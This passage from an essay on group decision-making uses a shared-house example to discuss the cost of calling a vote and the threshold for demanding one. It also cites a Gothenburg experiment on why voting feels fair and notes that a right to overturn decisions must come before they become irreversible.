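Suppose having the roof instead of the shed is worth 100 euros to Gus, and he thinks a vote has a 40 per cent chance of changing the result. He will ask for one if he would pay less than 40 euros to avoid the trouble of asking. He might pay more than that to avoid arguing with Ana in front of everyone, but probably not to avoid sending a private message.

The number of people needed to call a vote matters for the same reason. If it took four of the seven housemates, the four who preferred the roof would first have to find one another, and each might believe the others were happy with the shed. Letting any one person call a vote avoids this problem. Someone could then demand a vote on every purchase, but at worst the housemates would vote on everything, as many groups already do.

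The Gothenburg experiment gives some reason to think that an observer's decisions could be more acceptable if members can overturn them by vote, even if they never do. Voting seemed fairer there largely because students felt they had influence, and the power to overturn a decision also gives people influence. But voting had a further effect that neither the students' sense of influence nor their opinion of the decision explained. Perhaps they valued taking part in the vote as equals, which members don't do if no vote is held. Persson and colleagues didn't test a vote held in reserve, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

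The right to demand a vote is useful only while the group can still change the decision. If the observer announces the roof repair on Friday and the builders start on Saturday, a housemate who was away until Sunday can still demand a vote, but it will be too late to choose the shed.
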